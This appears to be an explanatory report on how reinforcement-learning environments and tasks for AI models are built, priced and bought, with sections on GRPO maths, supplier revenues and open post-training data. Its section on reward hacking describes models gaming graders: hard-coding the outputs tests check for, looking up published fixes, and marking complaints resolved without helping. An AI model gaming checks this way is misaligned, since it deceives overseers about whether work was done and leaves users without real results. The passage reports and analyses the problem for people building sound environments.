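An environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking a button, and the files and software that respond to them. A task is a prompt that gives the model a goal, together with a grader that checks whether the model reached it. An attempt, also called a rollout or a trajectory, is everything the model writes and does between reading the prompt and stopping. People in the industry use these terms loosely, and some call a single task with its files an environment.

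Coding tasks often start from a real bug. Suppose an open-source calendar program crashes on 29 February. A user reports the problem, and a volunteer fixes it and adds two tests. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe how builders can turn such a fix into a task:

1. The builder copies the program as it was just before the fix and puts it in a container, an isolated package with everything the program needs to run.
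2. The user's bug report becomes the prompt.
3. The volunteer's two tests and the program's older tests become the grader.
4. The builder runs all the tests without the volunteer's fix and then with it. The task is valid only if at least one test fails without the fix, every such test passes with it, and no other test breaks.

The model then reads the program's files, edits them and runs commands. When it stops, the grader runs the tests. The attempt scores 1 if the new tests pass and the older ones still do, and 0 otherwise.

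Office tasks need more preparation. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a recorded talk, Mercor's chief executive Brendan Foody describes a legal example. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a real project and outlined the emails, messages and files to go with it. AI models helped write these documents, and Mercor loaded them into clones of Google's office programs. The task is to compare the maximum liability of a tanker company and an energy company under an oil law. The model has to find the relevant documents, work out both figures and write an answer, which the grader scores with the lawyers' rubric.

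Some office tasks have simpler graders. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in early 2026, describe a clone of Excel in which the model has to summarise revenue by region. The grader compares the model's table with a reference solution. A clone like this can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

### New training data from every attempt

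A model writes new tokens each time it attempts a task, whereas a web page contains the same tokens however often a developer trains on it. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates that an average attempt at a leading developer's tasks takes about 100,000 tokens. At that length, 64 attempts at a task would produce 6.4 million tokens, about as many as 50 books, from a prompt shorter than a page. A later model would solve the same task differently and produce millions more.

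These tokens are synthetic data, so a shortage of human text does not limit their number. But most of them contain only what the model could already write. The new information comes from the software's responses and the grader's scores, and 64 pass-or-fail scores contain at most 64 bits.

Developers can also keep the successful attempts and use them as examples in mid-training or supervised fine-tuning. This takes only one good attempt per task, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores. A founder told Barber and Denain that companies trailing the leaders often prefer fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run.

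### Why a task must be neither too hard nor too easy

A widely used training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt each task several times and compares the scores. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the formula for an attempt's advantage:

A = (r − m)/s

Here r is the attempt's score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one.

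If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If only one of 64 attempts passes, its advantage is 7.94, so a rare success has a large effect on the model.

If all the attempts fail or all pass, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The developer pays for the computing, but the model learns nothing from the task. For a task that the model passes with probability p, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance of this outcome in a group of G attempts as p^G + (1 − p)^G.

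At a pass rate of 2 percent, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.98^64, or about 27 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 73 percent. The table shows how often a group contains both successes and failures:

| Pass rate | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent | 12 percent |
| 2 percent | 28 percent | 73 percent | 92 percent |
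| 30 percent | 99.7 percent | nearly 100 percent | nearly 100 percent |
| 98 percent | 28 percent | 73 percent | 92 percent |
| 100 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*DAPO* dropped every problem whose 16 attempts had all passed or all failed, and kept drawing new problems until each batch was full. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. It was the last of five changes to the method, so the gain might have been different if it had been added earlier.

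The number of problems the model always solved kept rising during training. Training therefore uses up tasks in a way it does not use up text, so a developer needs harder tasks as its models improve.

More attempts can make a task usable for training if the model solves it 0.1 percent of the time, but not if the model never solves it. Builders can make some of these unsolved tasks easier by giving the model the first part of a solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the length of this hint until the model succeeds at a chosen rate. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 percent of the paper's hard mathematics problems within 16 attempts, and the hints made many of the others usable for training.

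Buyers set their difficulty targets accordingly. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, unless a second person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, since the hardest may become learnable later in training. The same interviewee suggested replacing tasks once the model passes them about 70 percent of the time. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that the ideal task is one the model fails on a single try but solves once or twice in 16 tries.

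### Reward hacking and faulty environments

Suppose a coding model tries to fix a bug seven times and fails each time. On the eighth attempt, it reads the tests and writes a program that returns the outputs they check for, without fixing the bug. The tests pass, so this attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. Training then makes the model more likely to use this trick. Getting a high score from a grader without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking.

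Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grader, is a defect in the data, like a wrong label on a photograph. A wrong label usually affects one example, but a model can exploit the same grader flaw repeatedly. The problem is worst on hard tasks, where this may be the only way the model can earn a reward.

Other tricks depend on what the model can access in the environment. Barber and Denain describe models that search for a published solution or look up later versions of a program that already contain the fix. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, gives the example of a customer-service task that rewards the model for marking a complaint as resolved, so the model learns to click "resolve" without helping the customer.

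Faults in an environment can also lower the score for good work. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes a simulated customer database that sometimes returns data several minutes old. A sales model that acts sensibly on the old data loses points and learns to avoid the correct procedure. If an environment keeps files from a previous attempt, the model can get credit or blame for something it did not do.

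Builders look for these faults by running a model on the task and reading what it did. Foody says Mercor uses automatic checks and human reviewers to examine ten scored attempts and see whether better work got higher scores. For coding tasks, running the tests with and without a known fix catches graders that accept the original bug or reject a correct solution, but not graders that accept a trick. One founder told Barber and Denain that closing such loopholes takes many rounds of changes.

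Builders also need to separate the model's failures from failures caused by the environment. Auriel W recommends excluding attempts in which the software broke, and fixing the environment before doing anything else if it causes more than 5 percent of attempts to fail.

Changing the question can make grading more reliable too. *DAPO* used a model to rewrite maths questions so that each answer was a whole number, because a program could not easily recognise every correct way of writing the original answers. If the original answer was (3 + √5)/2, for instance, the new answer could be 10, the sum of 3, 5 and 2. This produced 17,000 problems that a very simple grader could mark, but few kinds of office work allow such a change.

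### What tasks and environments cost

Most people who discussed prices with Barber and Denain said a single task costs $200 to $2,000. A few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a detailed clone of a product such as the workplace messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000.

Builders can spread the cost of a website clone over many tasks. If a $300,000 clone supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Developers can also reuse a clone for later models. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website clones to train its ChatGPT agent.

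Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones, so a builder earns about the same from one exclusive buyer as from four or five who share the product. Exclusivity keeps rivals from training on the same tasks. Smaller AI companies more often buy ready-made collections, according to Foody.

Foody gave newer prices in the talk, from around mid-2026. Mercor's tasks cost between $50 and $10,000, and the example price for a legal task was $2,000. Some leading AI companies may buy 50,000 tasks a month. A task that takes ten hours of expert time at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500, to which it adds its profit margin.

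Longer tasks will probably cost more. Foody says agents mostly do not yet train on work that takes over ten hours, and he expects demand for tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. If an expert has to complete a 100-hour task once to check that it is possible, that check alone costs $15,000 at the same hourly rate.

The main limit on supply is quality control. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher also complained that many sellers use AI to produce copies of websites that are too buggy to be useful. Even buyers with enough money may therefore struggle to get enough good tasks.

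Coding environments also need programs for models to work on. Demand is so high that Kourabi and Patel believe companies are buying failed start-ups for their private code, which they can use to build new tasks.

### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

Erdil and colleagues argue that AI companies should pay much more for each task because training on it is expensive. They run Mechanize, which sells coding environments, and their article ends by inviting software engineers to join. They have an obvious interest in high prices, but anyone can check their arithmetic.

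They value computing at $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output. If xAI used its chips for training instead, it would give up that income. Attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and had been growing about fivefold a year, so the team expected 500,000 tokens a year later. With 64 attempts per task, one training run would cost

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

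for each task. They assume that a developer uses the task in five runs, including experiments, for a total of $2,400. It would then make little sense, they argue, to save money with a $100 task that teaches the model less. They predicted that companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

The cost of compute affects whether expensive tasks are worth buying. If training on each task costs $2,400, a $200 task costs $2,600 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. The expensive task is the better purchase if the model learns at least 1.7 times as much from it. If training costs only $240, the totals are $440 and $2,240, and the model has to learn more than five times as much from the expensive task. Erdil and colleagues do not measure how much more a model learns from an expensive task, so their argument depends heavily on the compute figure.

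That figure is probably too high for the average task. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that compute for a hard programming task costs between $10 and $1,000 per training run. In the comments, Greenblatt agreed with the direction of Mechanize's argument but thought it overstated average spending per environment by perhaps ten times or more. Many tasks are short, and customers may pay three times what the computing costs. AI companies also know how to buy more chips quickly, while the supply of good environments is harder to expand.

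Foody said Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of compute, or roughly $280 per task. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the compute. Leading companies train larger models and may make more attempts, so their compute costs could be much higher.

Mercor's example price of $2,000 is close to what Mechanize predicted for 2026. But Mercor also sells tasks for $50, so buyers evidently still find some cheap tasks worth spending compute on.

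### Generating tasks automatically

Software can produce many more tasks than experts can. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that applied the steps in the calendar example to 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs. A model worked out how to install each program, and automatic tests rejected candidates that did not work. Only about 5 percent passed, but buying that many tasks (21,336) at $200 to $2,000 each would cost between $4 million and $43 million.

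Another project, SWE-smith, adds bugs to working programs, so it doesn't need to find real ones. A model can introduce a subtle error or undo an old fix, and a simple script can remove a loop or swap the two branches of an if-else statement. The project keeps a bug if it makes at least one existing test fail. One program can supply many tasks this way, although artificial bugs may differ from the ones programmers make.

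The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the software site GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning only on automatically generated tasks that involve using software tools substantially improved scores on three outside tests of tool use. Some of the generated tasks were difficult even for leading models from other companies.

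Smaller models benefit too. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), models with 8 and 14 billion parameters practised only on generated tasks in simulated environments, then matched or beat some 32-billion-parameter models on tests of tool use. These results are hard to reconcile with Mechanize's prediction that leading companies will move away from generated tasks.

Foody replies that generation fails where the grader needs judgement. A company trying to improve its best model cannot rely on that model to identify what is wrong with its own legal memos. The model may get half the criteria right, which leaves too many errors for training. Foody makes exceptions for some code, for cybersecurity, where one model can attack and another defend, and for training weaker models on tasks a stronger one wrote.

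The distinction is sensible, even though Mercor earns its money from human experts. A model can generate a coding task that it cannot solve, because breaking a working program is easier than repairing it, and the program's own tests can grade the repair. A slide deck has no such tests, but models already help build these tasks by writing the documents in an environment, while experts supply the outline, the task and the rubric.

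### Does practice in one environment help in others?

If practice with one program made a model better at using every other program, a few good environments might be enough. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested this with two small Qwen models and five simple environments. They trained each model in one environment and tested it in all five. These are the changes in score, in points, for the model with 7 billion parameters:

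| Training environment | Activity | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Online shopping | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | Answering questions with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | Crafting items in a text game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | Household chores in text | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | Moving around a grid | +21.8 | −3.2 |

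The average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. Practice did carry over within an environment. Training the model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones by 60 points.

Similar environments helped each other more. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the model came to depend on that list.

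Training on all five environments avoided this specialisation and gave good results in each. The models were small and the environments were much simpler than an office, so the exact numbers may not apply to leading models. But DeepSeek saw a similar limit in a far larger model. Reinforcement learning with only code and search environments did not improve its scores on the three tool-use tests where training on the generated tasks had improved them.

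Mercor reports better transfer from realistic tasks. GLM 4.7's score on corporate law rose from 4.7 to 26.6 percent after the model was trained on the 1,800 tasks. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that the model also improved on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, and on an older Mercor test that did not include folders of documents. These tests involve related kinds of professional work, so they are weaker evidence of transfer to very different tasks.

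Adding environments does not always help. In *EnvFactory* (2026), three small models improved steadily as the number of automatically built environments grew from 50 to 75 and then 85. The last gain was smaller, but that step added only ten environments instead of 25. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), which studies models that work with images as well as text, success in unfamiliar environments peaked at 36.4 percent with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6 percent with 160. The training data had grown with the number of environments, so a lack of practice in each one does not explain the decline. A carefully selected subset with less than a fifth of the data did better than the full set.

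The kind of environment matters as well as the number. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that practice carries over better from environments that give the model a lot of information to process and require more complex planning. One way to build such environments is to combine programs. For example, a task might require a code editor, a browser and a messaging program, with a colleague asking for a change halfway through.

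*CompoWorld* (2026) compared training on combined environments with training on separate ones, using 1,000 recorded attempts from each kind. On AutomationBench, a test it had not trained for, the model scored 12.8 after training on separate environments and 33.3 after training on combined ones. On a set of banking tasks, the model scored 9.6 and 17.5 respectively, and the 9.6 was slightly below its score before this training. The study used supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not hold for reinforcement learning.

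## What AI companies spend on data and what the money can buy

A practice task or an hour of a lawyer's time has a fairly well-known price, but total spending on data is harder to establish. AI companies rarely publish their data budgets, and most of the large suppliers are private. The best figures come from leaked documents, unnamed insiders and executives, so some are much more reliable than others:

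| What the figure covers | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor's revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million | Financial documents |
| Mercor's run rate, mid-2026 | over $2 billion | Its chief executive's post on X |
| Handshake's run rate from AI training, 2026 | nearly $1 billion | Two people familiar with its finances |
| Surge's revenue, 2024 | over $1 billion | Press reports |
| Surge's run rate, May 2026 | $1.4 billion | A second-hand account of a Bloomberg report |
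| All spending by AI companies, 2025 | over $10 billion | Rough estimates by investors and insiders |
| Anthropic's spending on RL environments over a year | over $1 billion | A plan under discussion in 2025 |
| OpenAI's purchases of training data in one year | $500 million | An internal forecast |
| Chinese developers' yearly spending with US suppliers | about $500 million | Two entrepreneurs citing other people's estimates |

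A run rate is usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, it is much higher than revenue over the past year.

### Revenue at the suppliers

Mercor's figure for the first half of 2026 is the most reliable because The Information, a technology news site, took it from financial documents. The documents also show that revenue in those six months was 70 percent higher than in all of 2025, so 2025 revenue was about $360 million.

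Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, gave the run rate on X and wrote that it had doubled in four months, according to 中财网's *Mercor估值飙至200亿美元 AI收入四个月翻倍* (2026). 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese account of the documents, reports that Mercor forecasts $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. If growth is steady, Mercor will bring in about $1.2 billion in the second half, for a total of $1.8 billion in 2026.

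Mercor reportedly pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. Contractors receive about two thirds of the company's revenue, so this implies revenue of roughly $2.2 billion a year, which supports Foody's figure.

Handshake's numbers are harder to reconcile. *Feeding the machine* gave a run rate of $150 million for November 2025, but The Information reports that the company's run rate from AI training was $550 million in January 2026 and later rose to nearly $1 billion. Either the business nearly quadrupled in two months or the two sources' figures measure different things, such as revenue before and after paying the experts.

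The newer Surge figure is weak evidence because it comes from an article on a jobs site for data workers, *Scale AI Slashed Contractors as Surge AI Quietly Hit $1.4B Run Rate* (Pietro R., 2026). The article credits Bloomberg.

### What suppliers keep, and what gets counted twice

These amounts are mostly gross revenue, meaning everything customers pay. SiliconANGLE (2025) made this point about Mercor's earlier run rates, because the company passes much of the money on to experts. If a developer pays Mercor $150 for an hour of a chemist's time, the chemist gets about $100.

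Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. At 33 percent, Mercor kept about $200 million of the $614 million in revenue, from which it still had to pay its own staff and other expenses. It expects the margin to reach 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030. Mercor could raise its margin by selling more ready-made tasks and environments, because it can sell the same ones to several customers without paying the experts again.

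Gross revenue is the right measure of what customers spend, but adding it up across suppliers can count the same money twice. Suppliers sometimes get workers through one another. Scale AI once asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, and other suppliers came to Handshake for experts before Handshake entered the market itself. Suppose a developer pays Scale $100 for a coding example, Scale pays Mercor $80 of that, and Mercor pays an engineer $55. Together, the two suppliers would report $180 in gross revenue, although the developer spent only $100.

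*Feeding the machine* gives an estimate that AI companies spent over $10 billion on data in 2025, but warns that no good statistics exist. It also gives a reported forecast of $2 billion in 2025 revenue for Scale and a run rate of $100 million for Micro1, another supplier. Adding Surge's 2024 revenue, Mercor's $360 million and Handshake's $150 million brings the total to about $3.6 billion. Some of that may be double counted, and Scale's figure also includes software for governments and businesses.

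The other $6 billion or more would have to come from growth at Surge, the many smaller suppliers and the developers' own data teams. That is possible, but the public figures account for only about a third of the estimate.

### Data budgets compared with compute and pay

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had considered spending more than $1 billion on RL environments within a year. Barber and Denain repeat this figure, but it was planned spending, and Anthropic may have spent more or less.

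Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Neither that summary nor the list of the filing's ten main points in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) includes a figure for training data.

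If Anthropic did spend $1 billion a year on environments, half a year's spending would equal about 6 percent of its $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure costs. The percentage would be higher for training compute alone, because the $8.945 billion also covers running Claude for customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended filing that Anthropic's short-term compute cost $5 billion in the third quarter. That is five times the yearly plan for environments.

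Data is an even smaller share of spending in OpenAI's forecast. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a one-year budget of $500 million for acquiring training data, a cost the company expected to fall. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reports that OpenAI forecast spending over $9 billion on training in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026. The data budget would be about 5 percent of the 2025 amount or 3 percent of the 2026 amount, depending on which year it covers.

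Staff cost far more than data too. OpenAI set aside about $20 billion in stock for employees through 2030, more than $3 billion a year on top of their other pay. OpenAI's costs in 2025 totaled $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

OpenAI's forecast is hard to reconcile with the industry estimate. *Feeding the machine* attributes the vast majority of the $10 billion to about five companies. That would average nearly $2 billion per company, almost four times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI may count expert work under another heading, or the industry estimate may be too high. But even $2 billion would be about a fifth of what OpenAI expected to spend on training in 2025.

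Leading developers could therefore afford to buy several times more data if suppliers could make enough of it at the required quality.

### What $1 billion buys

Suppose an AI company tried to replace web text by paying people to write. The cost per token is

c = 0.75 × w/v

where w is hourly pay, v is the number of words written per hour, and 0.75 is the average number of words in a token. At $50 an hour and 1,000 words an hour, each token costs 3.75 cents. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the one for Llama 3, would cost $563 billion. The work would take 11.25 billion hours, or a year of full-time writing by 5.6 million people. If a supplier managed them and kept a third of the price, the bill would rise to $844 billion.

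The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Kind of work | Words per hour | Hourly pay | Cost of a million tokens | Cost of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional writing | 250 | $150 | $450,000 | $6.8 trillion |
| Ordinary writing | 1,000 | $50 | $37,500 | $563 billion |
| Non-stop typing | 2,400 | $10 | $3,125 | $47 billion |
| Recorded speech | 9,000 | $10 | $833 | $12.5 billion |

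A leading AI company could afford the last option, which costs less than OpenAI's forecast for training in 2026. But it would have to find 625,000 people willing to talk for 40 hours a week for a year, and most of what they said would probably be small talk or things already explained better on the web. Scanning used books costs roughly $83 per million tokens, a tenth as much as the talk would, and books are edited. Licensing new books at HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title costs about $42,000 per million tokens, slightly more than paying someone $50 an hour to write new text.

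At the ordinary writing rate, $1 billion buys about 27 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus. AI companies therefore can't buy enough text to replace the web, except text that few developers would want.

Paying people to write can fill particular gaps in open datasets. The open corpus of South African languages has only 819,000 tokens of isiNdebele, compared with 320 million of isiZulu. Paying isiNdebele speakers $50 an hour to write enough text to match isiZulu would cost about $12 million, which is a large sum for a university but a small one for an AI company.

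Practice tasks are a better use of the money for a developer that already has enough text. At $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, or 20 to 200 times the number of coding tasks DeepSeek took from GitHub to train V3.2. Foody estimates that some leading companies may buy 50,000 tasks a month, or 600,000 a year. Those would cost between $120 million and $1.2 billion, so Anthropic's reported plan is plausible for a company buying mostly expensive tasks.

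Buying tasks also produces far more training text than spending the same money on writers. A model that practised on 500,000 tasks, with 64 attempts per task and 100,000 tokens per attempt, would write 3.2 trillion tokens. This is about 120 times the 27 billion tokens of human writing that the money would buy, but the developer also has to pay for the compute, and most of the tokens contain only what the model could already write.

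These budgets can also cover large orders for rubrics. If a rubric takes ten hours of expert work at $100 an hour, the experts' pay for 100,000 rubrics is $100 million. If the supplier keeps a third of the price, the buyer pays $150 million.

### Sales to Chinese developers

Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces the number to two entrepreneurs in the business, who based it on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all kinds of data work, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that nobody has given a separate estimate for RL environments.

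The known sales are much smaller. Chinese developers provided about 2 percent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter, or $40 million a year at its mid-2026 run rate. AfterQuery, a smaller supplier, gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Together, these sales make up less than a fifth of the estimated $500 million, so other suppliers must sell a lot more to China if the estimate is right.

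Chinese developers want much the same data as American ones. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. A ready-made task is equally useful to developers in either country, though they can't use it if another customer has paid for exclusive use.

Some Americans want suppliers to stop selling training data to Chinese customers. US Representative Michael McCaul warned suppliers to give up those customers if they want government contracts, according to People's Daily's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), a Chinese state-media article critical of the demand. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the US government could block the sales under existing law.

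Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of Scale AI and Micro1, which compete with Mercor, have also criticised it for selling to Chinese clients. Foody denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Mercor still plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese customers, two people told Osawa for *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

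### A few buyers and their suppliers

A data supplier learns a lot about its customers from their orders. An order for 10,000 chemistry tasks suggests that the developer's model is weak in chemistry and that the next version may be better. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Rival developers worried that Meta could learn their plans through Scale. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Demand at Handshake, another data supplier, tripled overnight.

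In September 2025, however, Scale's interim chief executive said the company was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and Scale told The Verge that its data business had grown every month since the deal. All the major developers already used several suppliers, so they could easily move work elsewhere.

Suppliers cannot replace a large customer as easily. Appen, an Australian data company, once got 80 percent of its revenue from Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon. Its market value fell from $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by late 2025.

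Mercor is similarly exposed, since 91 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make large AI models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. A breach at a shared supplier also puts its customers at risk, because attackers could learn about several developers' training plans at once.

Mercor is trying to find customers other than model makers. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced in November 2026 that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and described plans to help ordinary businesses test models and train their own. The company told investors that model makers would provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, an ambitious forecast given that they provide nearly all of it today.

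A founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies had recently moved substantially more of their training-data work in-house, which lets them avoid paying a supplier's margin and keep their training priorities secret. If this continues, suppliers' revenue will become a worse guide to spending on data, because it does not include what AI companies pay their own staff and contractors.

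## Open data for post-training and copying from stronger models

AI companies rarely share the tasks and rubrics they buy, but a developer with little money can download millions of post-training examples. Language models wrote most of the answers in these examples, so the value of the data depends on which models wrote it and on the paid data those models learned from.

### What anyone can download

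The Allen Institute for AI publishes the post-training data for its Olmo 3 models as Dolci. Dolci includes instruction examples, reasoning traces, preference pairs, and prompts with automatic graders for reinforcement learning. Other researchers reuse this data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, followed the Olmo recipe with 2.1 million instruction examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

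NVIDIA made some of the largest releases of 2026. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, and NVIDIA (2026) has released what it calls "major portions" of the fine-tuning data. These are some of the parts:

| Subject | Examples | Models that wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.7 million | DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant |
| Competitive programming | 3.5 million | OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b |
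| Chat | 1.3 million | Z.AI's GLM-5 |
| Work at a command line | 370,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Web research | 21,700 | gpt-oss-120b |

In September NVIDIA added a corpus of olympiad-level mathematical proofs and a set of problems for reinforcement learning. Both accompany *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), and their licence allows any use that gives credit. In its catalogue, NVIDIA recommends training reward models on HelpSteer3, which contains people's judgements of model answers.

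Open reinforcement learning (RL) environments are newer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) introduced NeMo Gym, a free collection of RL environments with the software to run them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes RL on 21 environments and 37 datasets, and most of those environments are in NeMo Gym.

The start-up Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, where anyone can share an environment. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Prime Intellect's Will Brown explains that the same environment can test a model, train it or help copy a larger one. To copy a large model, a developer has it attempt the tasks, keeps the attempts the grader scores highly, and fine-tunes a small model on them. Prime Intellect also pays bounties for new environments. Barber and Denain found that the bounties cover existing benchmarks, AI research tasks and questions from textbooks.

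### Olmo 3 from start to finish

Most downloadable models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the parameters but not the training data. Developers of fully open models, such as Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus, also publish the training data and copies of the model saved after each training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) used these copies to track how post-training changes a model.

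The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think used this data:

| Stage | Data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly web pages and academic PDFs | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Mathematics, code, questions and answers, some reasoning traces | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens, then averaged |
| Long documents | One third long documents, mainly scientific PDFs, and two thirds mid-training data | 100 billion tokens |
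| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests with reasoning traces and answers | 2.25 million examples |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with graders for mathematics, code, instructions and chat | 105,000 prompts |

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that renting the chips for all this training would cost $2.75 million. They later continued the reinforcement learning on the same prompts and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. They compared it with Alibaba's Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size that was trained on about six times as many tokens:

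| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 |

Olmo's large lead on IFBench is partly due to its reinforcement-learning prompts, which used constraints from a training set made to accompany that test. Qwen is clearly better at programming and logic. Even so, a nonprofit's model trained on published data performed nearly as well as a large company's model of the same size.

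NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra matches much newer open-weight models, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. That result is weaker evidence for open data, because NVIDIA also used private and purchased datasets.

### How to make an open dataset

Dolci's 467,000 Python examples show the usual method:

1. **Collect prompts.** The Olmo team took programming problems from four existing collections.
2. **Sample a stronger model.** Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, with its reasoning.
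3. **Check the answers.** OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote test cases, and the team kept only the solutions that passed.
4. **Filter the rest.** The team removed unfinished or repetitive reasoning, material with unclear licences, and examples that overlapped with benchmark questions.
5. **Publish the set.** Anyone can then train on it or use its prompts to make another set.

Checking the solutions can make the dataset more reliable than the model that wrote it. If the model solves a problem 30 percent of the time, the chance of at least one correct solution in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.7^16, or 99.7 percent. The published set can then contain a correct answer to nearly every such problem, if the tests are sound.

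Sampling many answers to each problem also makes a dataset look more varied than it is. A third of the 2.25 million reasoning examples (753,000) come from an earlier open set of mathematics problems with 16 answers each, so they cover only about 47,000 different problems.

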